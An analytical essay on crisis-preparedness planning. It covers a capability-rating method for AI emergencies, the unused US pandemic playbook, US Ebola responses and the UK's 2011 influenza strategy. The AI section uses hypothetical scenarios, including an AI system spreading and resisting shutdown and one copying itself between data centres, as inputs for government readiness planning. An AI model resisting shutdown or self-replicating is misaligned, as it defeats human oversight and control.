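| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI already begun improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the user have the authority? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
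| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios, although the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. Where several scenarios match the same combination, the method uses the most severe, regardless of likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove bias, but anyone who objects to the axes can see what they are and choose others, whereas critics of the 15 US scenarios had no such rule to dispute.

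Next they list 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "compute", for instance, make the ability to cut off the computing hardware that an AI system runs on. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
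- *Deployable*: could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared it?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?

The rater also gives two scores from 1 to 3. *Effectiveness* ranges from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. *Externalities*, or side effects, range from financial and operational costs alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger. Each scenario has a severity of 1 (a national crisis), 2 (a global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to human existence). Mengesha and colleagues keep the scales coarse because a small group of raters is more likely to agree on a rough ordering than on fine differences.

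Timing can change a capability's rating. Cutting off a data centre, for example, helps more in the first hour than in the second week. Raters therefore judge each capability at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action can still reach its target.

A government can then choose a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. The *no-regret* rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. It favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. The *insurance* rule counts the scenarios in which severity is at least 2 and a capability is both necessary and rated at least 2 for effectiveness. The paper's chart of results uses a stricter version that counts only scenarios with severity 3. Both rules weight all scenarios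 equally.

### A small example

The matrix below covers three capabilities and four scenarios, and its ratings are invented. E stands for effectiveness, X for side effects and S for severity. N marks a necessary capability, and a dash marks one that is not applicable.

| Capability | AI-run bank fraud (S = 1) | Attack on hospitals (S = 1) | Weeks-long blackout across continents (S = 2) | AI system spreading and resisting shutdown (S = 3) |
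|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination centre | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | E2, X1 |
| Power to shut data centres | – | E2, X3 | E3, X3, N | E3, X2, N |
| Public warning system | E2, X1, N | E1, X1 | E2, X1 | E1, X1 |

Under the no-regret rule, the coordination centre counts in all four scenarios, the warning system in two and the shutdown power in one. Under the insurance rule, the shutdown power counts in two, the coordination centre in one and the warning system in none. A government that can afford only one should therefore build the coordination centre if it follows the no-regret rule and acquire the shutdown power if it follows the insurance rule. The stricter version of the insurance rule also favours the shutdown power.

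The insurance rule ignores side effects, which is a strange omission when the power in question is to shut any data centre. A government with that power might use it in a false alarm or against its opponents. Insurance against one of the four threat classes could therefore make another, concentration of power, more dangerous.

The example also shows how a scenario set can favour some capabilities without anyone assigning weights. If two more scenarios were added with the same ratings as the last column, the shutdown power's no-regret count would rise from one to three, overtaking the warning system's, which would stay at two. The ranking would change because someone had written more scenarios about one danger, much as the Homeland Security Council did with terrorism, and not because that danger had become more likely.

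### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot that covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Their own team did the ratings, with at most two for each, and they say they do not hold the results strongly. A full exercise would cover 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, and each combination would need several expert raters to make up to five judgements.

Their tentative result is that coordination, meaning mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranks first under nearly every rule. If that holds up, a government could start work before its officials agree on which risks they most want to avoid. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

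Those steps seem worth taking, but the agreement between the rules supports them less than it appears to. Four of the five rules in the chart require an effectiveness score of at least 2, so they were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth requires a score of 3. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment leads with 32%. Raters also had to assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place. This favours coordination, because they scored a coordination centre as though the teams it would call on existed.

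The pilot also found that only one of the 13 capabilities was generally available to a government without preparation. Loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 at once, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may be no better prepared than one with none. But these findings are guesses about events that no state has dealt with, so they are more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a measure of readiness.

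### When a general plan is too vague

Critics of capability-based planning can object that a plan gives less guidance the less it assumes about the crisis. "Coordinate with allies" applies to almost every emergency but doesn't help a minister decide whether to close an airport. The operating-room checklists worked partly because they specified the next step for a particular crisis.

Some threats also need tools made specifically for them. The US list includes "mass prophylaxis", which means giving preventive medicine to a whole population. A city can practise the queues and paperwork for any disease, but the medicine depends on the disease, since antibiotics do not stop influenza. Caudle would have local responders prepare for common disasters and scale up for rare ones. That works for ambulances and shelters, but extra fire engines do not help a town detect radiation. Twelve of the departments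 that GAO interviewed said radiological and biological attacks were among the events they felt least prepared for.

*Threats or Capabilities?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon made a similar argument, saying it did not want to "over-optimize" its forces for a few scenarios. The idea drew many critics over the next eight years. The most consequential criticism grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and came from supporters of the ground forces, which gained little from being ready for other wars while they were fighting those two.

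But a specific plan can tie a government to the wrong threat, as critics say the UK's 2011 influenza strategy did when Covid-19 came. Governments usually compromise by writing a general plan with annexes for particular dangers, but it is hard to choose which dangers deserve an annex. The "deployable" gate suggests choosing those that call for measures a government could not put in place quickly enough once the crisis began. Reassigning staff or renting a building takes days, so it can wait until then. Developing a vaccine takes too long to leave that late, and so does passing a law on shutting down data centres if an AI system is already copying itself between them.

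Planners can often estimate how long a tool takes to build far better than they can predict which crisis will come. If building the tool would take longer than the crisis allows, the country must have it beforehand or go without. Whether the tool is worth having still depends on its price and the chance of needing it. A law costs little to draft, so even a very small chance may justify drafting it, but a finance ministry will want at least a rough idea of the odds before paying for a vaccine factory that could stand idle for 20 years.

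## Why did the US government not use its pandemic playbook in 2020?

When Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the White House already had a playbook for this kind of outbreak. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, had finished it in 2016. On March 25, 2020, Diamond and Toosi reported in Politico that the administration had not followed it (*Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook*). The playbook suited the new disease well, so it failed mostly because the government did not adopt it and lacked the capacity to carry it out.

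### What the playbook contained

Civil servants and political appointees wrote the playbook after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. According to Diamond and Toosi, these officials knew that world leaders had handled the start of that epidemic badly, and they wanted the next response to go better.

The main part of the playbook is two sets of tables, called rubrics. The international rubric is for a disease still spreading abroad, and the domestic rubric is for a disease inside the United States. Each divides an outbreak into stages, and each stage has questions for named agencies, followed by decisions for a named level of government. For example, once an outbreak abroad becomes a "credible threat", the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other agencies have to estimate how fast it is spreading and assess whether testing is keeping up. Senior officials then have to decide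 whether there is enough money, and the playbook recommends that they settle early whether to ask Congress for more.

The domestic stages have triggers. A single human case of a pathogen of pandemic potential, anywhere in the world, begins the "elevated threat" stage. Several confirmed cases make it a "credible threat". The response itself begins when a new virus is spreading efficiently between people anywhere, or when the health secretary declares a public health emergency. None of these triggers depends on a forecast, which is useful because forecasts are very uncertain. The playbook's estimate of deaths from a virulent new influenza ranges from 700,000 to 1.4 billion, a 2,000-fold difference.

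The National Security Council called this a "capabilities-based approach". It used the term loosely, since the playbook lists questions and decisions rather than capabilities to build. But the questions apply to almost any infectious disease. The playbook also names novel coronaviruses among the pathogens that should cause heightened concern, and lists SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses, in its first tier of threats.

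The playbook had two weaknesses that limited how much it could have helped. One appears in its sample exercises, which apply its risk ratings to real outbreaks. The overall rating for Ebola in West Africa in March 2014 is "monitor", because earlier outbreaks had died out and experts were already in the field. Anyone following the playbook would therefore have watched and waited at the start of the epidemic that led officials to write it.

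The playbook's other weakness is that it says little about closing schools, cancelling large gatherings and working from home. It includes these measures in a short list of options in an appendix and gives no threshold for any of them, although it notes that such measures may be the only ones available when there are no drugs or vaccines.

### The first weeks of 2020

The table compares some of the playbook's items with what the government did.

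| Item in the playbook | Date of its trigger | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the agencies together | About January 9, when China announced a new coronavirus | Formed a task force in late January |
| Consider declaring a public health emergency | By January 11, with 41 reported cases | Declared one on January 31 |
| Decide early whether to ask Congress for money | By January 11 | Asked on February 24 |
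| Check that testing is keeping up | By January 11 | Sent out faulty test kits in early February; let more laboratories use their own tests on February 29 |
| Buy and distribute protective equipment | January 20–23, when China confirmed spread between people and closed off Wuhan | Announced a plan to buy 500 million masks on March 4 |
| Choose a single federal spokesperson | January 20–23 | Put the vice president in charge of the response on February 26 |

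The government took many of the steps in the playbook, but took some of them late. It declared an emergency about three weeks after the trigger for that step, and it requested money and bought masks about six weeks after the triggers for those. *Trump administration ignored pandemic playbook which would have secured ventilators and masks* (O'Connell, 2020) said in late March that under the playbook, federal buying should have begun two months earlier. That agrees with the dates in the table, but the headline's claim that the playbook would have secured the equipment is much stronger.

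### Two rehearsals

The Trump administration had also taken part in two exercises on pandemics. On January 13, 2017, a week before the inauguration, Obama's outgoing officials held a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined crisis, with about 30 members of the incoming team. One scenario was a new strain of influenza that became the worst pandemic since 1918. Politico reported in March 2020 that the hosts told the incoming team that ventilators and antiviral drugs could run short and that a unified national response would be essential. These were more the hosts' warnings than findings of the exercise, because a few hours of discussion cannot test a supply chain.

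The health department ran a more serious test, the Crimson Contagion exercises, from January to August 2019 with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The department's draft report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the department did not have clear legal powers or enough money to lead. States did not know how to request supplies, and US manufacturers could not make enough protective equipment.

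Five months before Covid-19, the government had evidence that it lacked capacity and that its officials were confused about their roles. The playbook could have reduced the confusion, because it named agencies and the level at which decisions should be made, but it could have done little to increase manufacturing capacity.

### Why nobody picked it up

White House officials told reporters that they knew of the playbook but that newer plans had replaced it, incorporating its lessons and those of more recent epidemics. O'Connell also notes that the administration had a briefing on the playbook in 2017 but never put it through the full process for making it official strategy.

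Other plans did exist. Free Government Information, a site about public access to government documents, collected three that Politico had mentioned: the National Biodefense Strategy, an annex on biological incidents to the government's general response plans, and a version of the health department's pandemic plan adapted to Covid-19. But the playbook was meant to complement the annex and the health department's pandemic plan, so those two did not make it redundant. And the adapted plan is dated March 13, more than seven weeks after the first US case. If newer plans had replaced the playbook, officials should have used them to make the same decisions on time. The White House's reply may explain why officials did not use the 2016 playbook, but it does not explain why the money and masks came so late.

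A second explanation is that no senior official was responsible for the playbook any more. Under the playbook, NSC staff were supposed to bring agencies together and coordinate decisions. In May 2018, a reorganisation disbanded the NSC's global health security team, led by Admiral Tim Ziemer, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026), an analysis for the health policy organisation KFF. The loss was smaller than critics sometimes suggest, since members of the team were still working in the White House, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted at the time. But they no longer had a senior official whose main job was pandemics. Hospitals, too, used checklists less regularly where nobody had the job of promoting them.

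Staff turnover made this worse. By March 2020, about two-thirds of the Trump representatives at the 2017 exercise had left the administration, according to Politico. They took with them whatever they had learned about pandemics, which was the benefit Eisenhower prized in planning.

Political distance is another plausible explanation, since a new administration has little reason to value a document written by its rivals. Its effect is hard to separate from that of turnover, because both come with a change of government. The Crimson Contagion exercise suggests that political distance was not the only cause. Trump's own health department ran it, yet the problems it found remained five months later, in January 2020. This is only weak evidence, though, because five months is a short time to fix a national shortage of mask factories.

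The last explanation, missing capacity, accounts for a poor response better than for an unused playbook. Early in the pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out nearly 72 million items of protective equipment, 90% of what it held. This was only about four items for each of the country's roughly 18 million health workers. According to a January 2025 report by the Biden White House, much of the equipment dated from the H1N1 influenza pandemic ten years before, and nobody had restocked it. President Obama was in office for most of those ten years, so his administration, which wrote the playbook, shares the blame for the shortage.

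The lost owner and the missing approval seem the best supported of these explanations, because they could account for both the slow start in January and the delays in February.

### What following it could have changed

The playbook's triggers prompted questions, and officials could have answered every one and still decided to wait. On the page about protective equipment, for example, if health workers do not have enough, the next question is whether the stockpile should release equipment to the states. In 2020, officials who followed that step would have turned to a stockpile that was about to run out.

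An earlier start would still have helped. Ordering masks in late January would have gained about six weeks, and senior officials would have learned of the shortage with more time to find other suppliers. The gain might have been modest, because China made about half of the world's masks and was keeping most of them by February. The playbook could not have fixed the CDC's faulty test kits, but regular questions about whether testing was keeping up might have led officials to let other laboratories help before the end of February.

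The largest possible gain was probably from limiting contact between people earlier. The White House issued its national guidelines on March 16. If infections were doubling every three days in early March, starting the same measures a week sooner would have meant about a fifth as many infections when they began (2^(7/3) is about 5). But the playbook gave the least help with this decision, since it had no threshold for such measures. Following it would probably have improved the supply of equipment and the organisation of the response more than the timing of the shutdown.

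### A longer playbook

In 2022 Congress tried to solve the problem of ownership by passing a law that created a permanent White House office, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in August 2023. Its staff peaked at 15, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, but a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the peak was more than 20.

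The office helped produce a new playbook of nearly 300 pages, which the Biden White House described in January 2025 as having three steps:

1. Within 24 hours of notice of a serious biological threat, the NSC brings the agencies together to assess it.
2. If the risk to the United States is significant, the agencies set up a joint structure within 24 to 48 hours, with leading and supporting roles fixed in advance.
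3. The agencies carry out the response under White House leadership, using annexes for problems that commonly arise.

The 2016 playbook already had a protocol for the first meeting. The deadlines and fixed roles addressed the confusion that Crimson Contagion had exposed. Biden's officials also gave every department a final copy, so using the document no longer depended on one office remembering that it existed. But the first step still required the NSC to have someone to call the meeting.

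Biden's officials said they had exercised the playbook "numerous times" and responded to 11 Ebola or Marburg outbreaks in four years. During Rwanda's Marburg outbreak in 2024, experimental vaccine reached health workers within eight days of the United States learning of the outbreak, and 22% of patients died, a low share for that disease. This is encouraging, but it is the administration's account of its own work and does not show which decisions came from the playbook. The speed also depended on Rwanda's government and years of earlier vaccine research.

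The handover in 2025 resembled the one in 2017. The week before the inauguration, the office's first director, Paul Friedrichs, took a copy of the playbook to a tabletop exercise with the incoming cabinet. He told NOTUS that every member attended except Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the future health secretary. The new administration inherited six of the office's staff, and all had left by the end of June, according to Think Global Health. The playbook moved to the NSC as the office emptied. Gerald Parker, the senior biosecurity official at the NSC, resigned in July.

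When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in September 2025, former officials complained that they could not see the usual coordination. A senior administration official told NOTUS that US staff were working alongside Congolese officials, but would not say who in the White House or elsewhere in the government was working on the response. The outbreak was only a limited test of the American arrangements, because Congo declared it over that December.

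### Ebola in 2026

A harder test came in May 2026, when laboratories confirmed another Ebola outbreak in Congo. It involved the Bundibugyo species, which had no available vaccine or treatment. By July 25 there were 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths. Michaud and Kates compared the US response with its responses to the two largest previous outbreaks.

| | West Africa, 2014 | Congo, 2018 | Congo, 2026 |
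|---|---|---|---|
| Early US funding | $21 million by August 2014 | $98 million in 11 months | $375 million pledged by June 19 |
| CDC emergency centre opened after confirmation | 110 days | 10 months | 2 days |
| Lead agency | USAID | USAID | State Department |

These figures support the administration's case that it acted quickly. The White House spokesman Kush Desai made that case in The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*, citing money, supplies, the evacuation of Americans and limits on travel. But the response may have been faster partly because the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the alarm sooner. It declared an international emergency two days after confirmation in 2026, but more than four months after the first cases in 2014. The CDC opened its centre on the day of the 2026 declaration.

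Money and speed also do not show whether the response worked. The 2026 outbreak produced almost as many cases in about ten weeks as the 2018 outbreak did in 22 months, but responders to the 2018 outbreak had a vaccine and gave it to more than 236,000 people. The faster rise in cases in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the American response.

The organisation of the response had changed more than its speed. The administration had dissolved USAID, the foreign aid agency that led both earlier responses, and had left the WHO. At first no White House official was specifically assigned to coordinate the response, although that had also been true in 2018. HealthDay's *Trump Admin Bars Key U.S. Researchers From Global Virus Response Talk* (2026) describes an email that allowed no more than three experts from the national infectious disease institute to join WHO meetings, and only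 to listen. The 2016 playbook relied on close work with both USAID and the WHO, so officials could not have followed it as written.

The playbook did allow for some of the administration's choices. Its options include restricting arrivals from affected countries, which the administration did in 2026, barring even US citizens who had recently been in Congo. The earlier Ebola responses had relied on screening and monitoring travellers.

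It is unclear whether anyone used the 2025 playbook. STAT's *As Ebola outbreak grows, Trump administration veers from previous government playbook* cites two former CDC officials and four people familiar with the plans, who said the administration began disregarding the plans within weeks of taking office. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably "pulled it out", but the official did not know how closely the administration was following the playbook.

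The White House defends its arrangements by saying that three councils, for national security, homeland security and domestic policy, share the work and so cover both global and domestic needs. It also says it is correcting the Biden administration's approach, which it associates with long lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Disagreement about lockdowns is a fair reason to rewrite parts of a predecessor's plan, but a weaker reason to set aside the pages on who calls the first meeting or how to evacuate a sick American, which any administration would need. Splitting the work among three councils could also bring back the uncertainty over who is in charge.

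In July 2026 the administration partly restored the old structure. It appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the pandemic office and returned the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu to the NSC. Brenner was the only health official in her office. Former officials told NOTUS that both women were well qualified but needed a full staff. The same month, American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested White House records on pandemic planning and coordination between agencies. The records may show whether anyone opened the playbook when the outbreak began.

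## Why did the UK drop its pandemic plan while Taiwan and South Korea used theirs?

The US playbook of 2016 suited Covid-19 well, but officials didn't use it. The UK's plan, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), was a poor fit because it was written for influenza and assumed that nobody could contain the virus. In March 2020 ministers abandoned the strategy and ordered a lockdown that officials had not planned. Taiwan and South Korea relied on arrangements they had made after earlier coronavirus outbreaks.

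By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900. The UK, with 67 million people to South Korea's 52 million, had recorded more than 70,000.

### What the strategy assumed

The Department of Health wrote the strategy with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. They expected a new influenza virus to spread across the world before anyone had identified it. People with influenza usually develop symptoms within two or three days, and a vaccine would take at least four to six months. The strategy concluded that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain the virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK, and warned planners not to rely on local measures to "buy time".

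Most of the department's other policies are consistent with that conclusion.

| Measure | Policy in 2011 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing borders | No plans to try | Cutting air travel by 90% would delay the peak by only one or two weeks |
| Screening arrivals | Normal port checks | No evidence of benefit, given how quickly influenza develops |
| Banning large events | Presumption against it | Little evidence that it slows influenza, and events keep up morale |
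| Closing schools | Possible locally at first, but generally not once the virus is established | Closures must be long to work, and they keep health workers at home |
| Masks for the public | No stockpile | Little evidence of benefit |
| Antiviral drugs | National stockpile | They shorten the illness and may prevent deaths |

In the department's worst-case planning scenario, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the UK population of 2020, that is about 837,500 deaths. The department asked local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. It stressed that these figures were not predictions. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, objects that planners prepared to manage these deaths and hardly considered how to prevent them.

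The case against containment is stronger for influenza than for Covid-19, because influenza spreads faster from one person to the next. If each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes three days, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round, after 30 days. If each round takes six days, only five rounds fit into the same period, and the fifth has 32 new cases. Contact tracers would then have far fewer people to find and more time to find them. Covid-19 was closer to the six-day example, since people typically took about five days to develop symptoms. It was still harder to contain than SARS, because people often passed it on before they felt ill.

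The department believed that planners could adapt the strategy to an outbreak of another disease, such as SARS, but its example was SARS "in health care settings", a much smaller problem than a coronavirus spreading through the whole country. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, officials in England set up a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections. It included testing, contact tracing and isolation, but only for small numbers of patients, and it had eight beds for airborne diseases. Neither the strategy nor the programme covered an epidemic like Covid-19, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why this gap existed.

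### How ministers gave it up

Hallett concludes that the strategy was never properly tested, because the government neither applied nor adapted it when the pandemic came. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told her that lockdown was an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". He said nobody had guidelines for when to start one or a clear idea of what it would achieve.

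Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the government abandoned the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". He thought its focus on dealing with a disaster, rather than preventing one, was a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus.

Hancock had been in charge of the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic. Hallett holds him partly responsible for its flaws, along with his predecessors, the officials who advised them and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She notes that he abandoned it too late to improve the country's preparedness. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, could not recall anyone advising him that the strategy needed updating.

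The two mistakes were also probably less separate than Hancock suggests, since the planners gave up on containment largely because influenza spreads so fast. In his favour, influenza almost disappeared from many countries in the winter of 2020–21, while Covid-19 restrictions were in force, so severe measures can evidently suppress it too. But ordinary winter influenza is easier to suppress than a new strain, because many people already have some immunity.

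When the government dropped the strategy is open to some doubt. Hallett writes that it was virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic, but until the middle of March 2020, much of what the government did resembled it. The borders stayed open, large sporting events went ahead, and on March 12 officials stopped testing and tracing in the community. They may have been following the document or only sharing its assumptions, but those assumptions seem to have lasted for weeks after the virus arrived.

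The delay probably led to more deaths. In her second report, published in November 2025 and covering decisions during the pandemic, Hallett described the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. She cited modelling in which a lockdown on March 16, a week earlier than the actual one, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That number depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people would have behaved. She also found that earlier and milder steps might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. This finding is more relevant to planning, because officials had no worked-out set of measures between advising people to wash their hands and ordering them to stay at home.

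Giving up the strategy's main assumption still looks like the right decision. On March 16, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to stop the virus. With measures that only slowed it, they expected about 250,000 deaths, which is within the range that local planners were asked in 2011 to prepare for. In the model at the start, officials do better not to use a plan once its fit is low enough, but the government had no second plan.

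### What the exercises had found

Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19. Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, arranged a one-day tabletop exercise called Exercise Alice after an outbreak of MERS in South Korea. According to Public Health England (2016), she was concerned about her own country's ability to handle a large outbreak. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts.

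The participants asked many of the questions that ministers would face in 2020. They discussed whether to make isolation compulsory, whether to house people in hotels, and how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. They ended with 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

As with the US playbook, part of the problem was that no one was made responsible for these actions. The health department's most senior civil servant told Hallett that some were partly done, but officials never completed the briefing on South Korea or the work on quarantine. When asked for a record of what had happened to each action, UKHSA (2023), the agency that took over from Public Health England, replied that several had been outside its predecessor's remit and pointed to guidance on MERS that Public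 Health England had published.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency groups and six prisons. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. They also found that participants relied on their memories of swine flu instead of the plans, even though the plans were written for the kind of crisis being rehearsed.

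Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. Its lessons were mostly about coping with a widespread outbreak, such as finding more hospital staff, care home places and mortuary space. Officials could have acted on all of them and still had no system for mass testing.

Ministers came close to a broader lesson in February 2017, when they agreed at a meeting after Cygnus that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission, including keeping people at home if their work was not essential. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the follow-up work. By April, the board had an outline work plan that no longer included those measures.

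The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Officials had drafted a pandemic bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and had finished some of the work on handling large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. That can explain only part of the delay, because the board had missed its original early 2018 deadline before those preparations peaked. Two ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer had also helped. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it who could then move to the pandemic response, and officials learned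 more about the supply of medicines.

### What Taiwan and South Korea did

Taiwan had more than 300 cases of SARS in 2003. The next year, the government created a national health command centre with a unit to direct the response to epidemics. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*, which Wang, Ng and Brook published in the medical journal JAMA in March 2020, describes how quickly the government acted. On December 31, 2019, the day China reported the outbreak, officials boarded planes from Wuhan to check passengers. The government activated the epidemic unit on January 20, and over the next five weeks the unit took at least 124 measures, covering border controls, quarantine, case finding, mask supply, schools and help for businesses.

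The list of 124 measures is a record of what officials did. It is good evidence that Taiwan acted early and on many fronts, but it does not show that anyone followed a plan written in advance. Taiwan had certainly prepared an organisation with the authority to act.

Hallett describes the same pattern. Taiwan rapidly increased testing, took only days to find people who might have been exposed, and required them to quarantine. Her account is second-hand, from a statement by Hunt, the former UK health secretary, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues on the early travel restrictions and the use of quarantine.

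The 2015 MERS outbreak, in which 186 people fell ill and 38 died, prompted South Korea's preparations. The outbreak cost its economy an estimated $10 billion, according to Public Health England's *Disease detectives* (2019). Afterwards, South Korea added isolation beds, built a network of public and private laboratories, and changed its rules so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

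South Korea soon used those rules. Reuters reported in March 2020 that health officials had met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station on January 27, when the country had four confirmed cases. The officials asked for a test and promised fast approval, and regulators approved the first company's test about a week later.

South Korean officials had also just rehearsed for an outbreak. On December 17, 2019, about two dozen specialists held a tabletop exercise in which a family came home from China with pneumonia of unknown cause. According to a second Reuters report, they worked out how to identify the virus and test for it, and used those methods when the first suspected patient arrived on January 20. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, called it blind luck. The timing was lucky, but the team had a reason for choosing the scenario. Lee said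 South Korea was doing fairly well on influenza and his team worried about a new coronavirus.

### Plan, experience or capacity?

The South Korean exercise and Exercise Alice had similar scenarios, so foreseeing a coronavirus does not by itself explain the difference between the countries. The UK had also already recorded the right lesson from SARS. In 2005 its Health Protection Agency noted that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home had controlled the disease in other countries without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

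Recent experience of outbreaks is the most popular explanation, and it must be part of the answer. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS, and England had five of MERS between 2012 and June 2019. A finance minister who has seen an outbreak cost the economy $10 billion has good reason to pay for laboratories that may stand idle. The last pandemic the UK had faced was mild, and Hallett thinks it gave the country a false sense of security.

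Experience of an earlier outbreak doesn't guarantee a good response, though. Canada had 44 deaths from SARS, mostly around Toronto, but its death rate from Covid-19 in 2020 was more than ten times South Korea's. Countries can also respond well without that experience. New Zealand had no serious outbreak of SARS or MERS, and its pandemic plan, like the UK's, was for influenza, but it closed its border in March 2020 and eliminated the first wave. However, it is much more isolated than the UK and had longer to prepare.

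A lack of testing and tracing capacity seems to best explain what happened in the first weeks. The head of Public Health England told the Hallett inquiry that his agency had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing, and that nobody had taken steps before the pandemic to expand laboratory capacity. In 2016 the health department had also paused a study of quarantine in East Asia because it had other priorities. Even if British ministers had decided in January 2020 to follow South Korea's plans in full, they would not have had enough tests or contact tracers to do so.

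The 2011 strategy helps explain why that capacity was missing. Planners who believe nobody can stop a virus have little reason to pay for a system that finds every case. They will buy antiviral drugs and prepare mortuaries, as the UK did. A bad plan can therefore do harm years before a crisis by directing money to the wrong things, and ministers cannot undo that harm by dropping the plan when the crisis comes. The simple model omits this harm, which occurs whether or not officials use the plan.

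This judgement rests on a few countries that differ in many other ways. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. The UK received many infected travellers from Italy, Spain and France in February and March 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus had spread there. Containment also delayed many infections rather than preventing them, and most Covid deaths in Taiwan and South Korea came in 2022. By then most people there had been able to get a vaccine, so the delay, which the Department of Health had thought impossible to achieve, still saved many lives.

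### A plan with an expiry date

Hallett wants the UK to have a new strategy for all national emergencies, covering a wide range of scenarios and possible responses, with a full reassessment at least every three years. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, suggested going further and giving critical documents an expiry date, so that a plan would lapse unless somebody reviewed it.

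An expiry date would stop a plan from surviving through neglect, but it is less clear that it would have fixed this one. In 2017, under Hunt, the government reaffirmed its policy of relying on voluntary advice. Officials noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", but Hallett learned that they meant only minor changes. A review every three years could easily have produced an updated strategy with the same central assumption. Hallett's proposal to have outside experts challenge official thinking may therefore matter more than an expiry date. Jarvis, a minister, reports in a written answer to Parliament (*UK Resilience Academy*, 2026) that the Cabinet Office has developed a programme in which independent experts examine the country's most serious risks.

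Hallett criticises officials for producing long documents when they should have been building infrastructure, but her own strategy would need a section on each type of emergency, published modelling and an assessment of every group at risk. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, told her that the Treasury lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett replies that she wants a range of options worked out in advance, not a script. That seems reasonable for measures such as lockdown and quarantine, which could help against many diseases. The health department's most senior civil servant went further and said that it had been "overreliant on plans, period".

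The government has since moved towards planning around capabilities. It set up a single ministerial committee on resilience in July 2024, according to UK Government (2025), and the Cabinet Office has compared existing response plans with the country's capabilities to look for gaps. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) also describes an all-hazards approach, with national stockpiles and expert response teams ready for any emergency.

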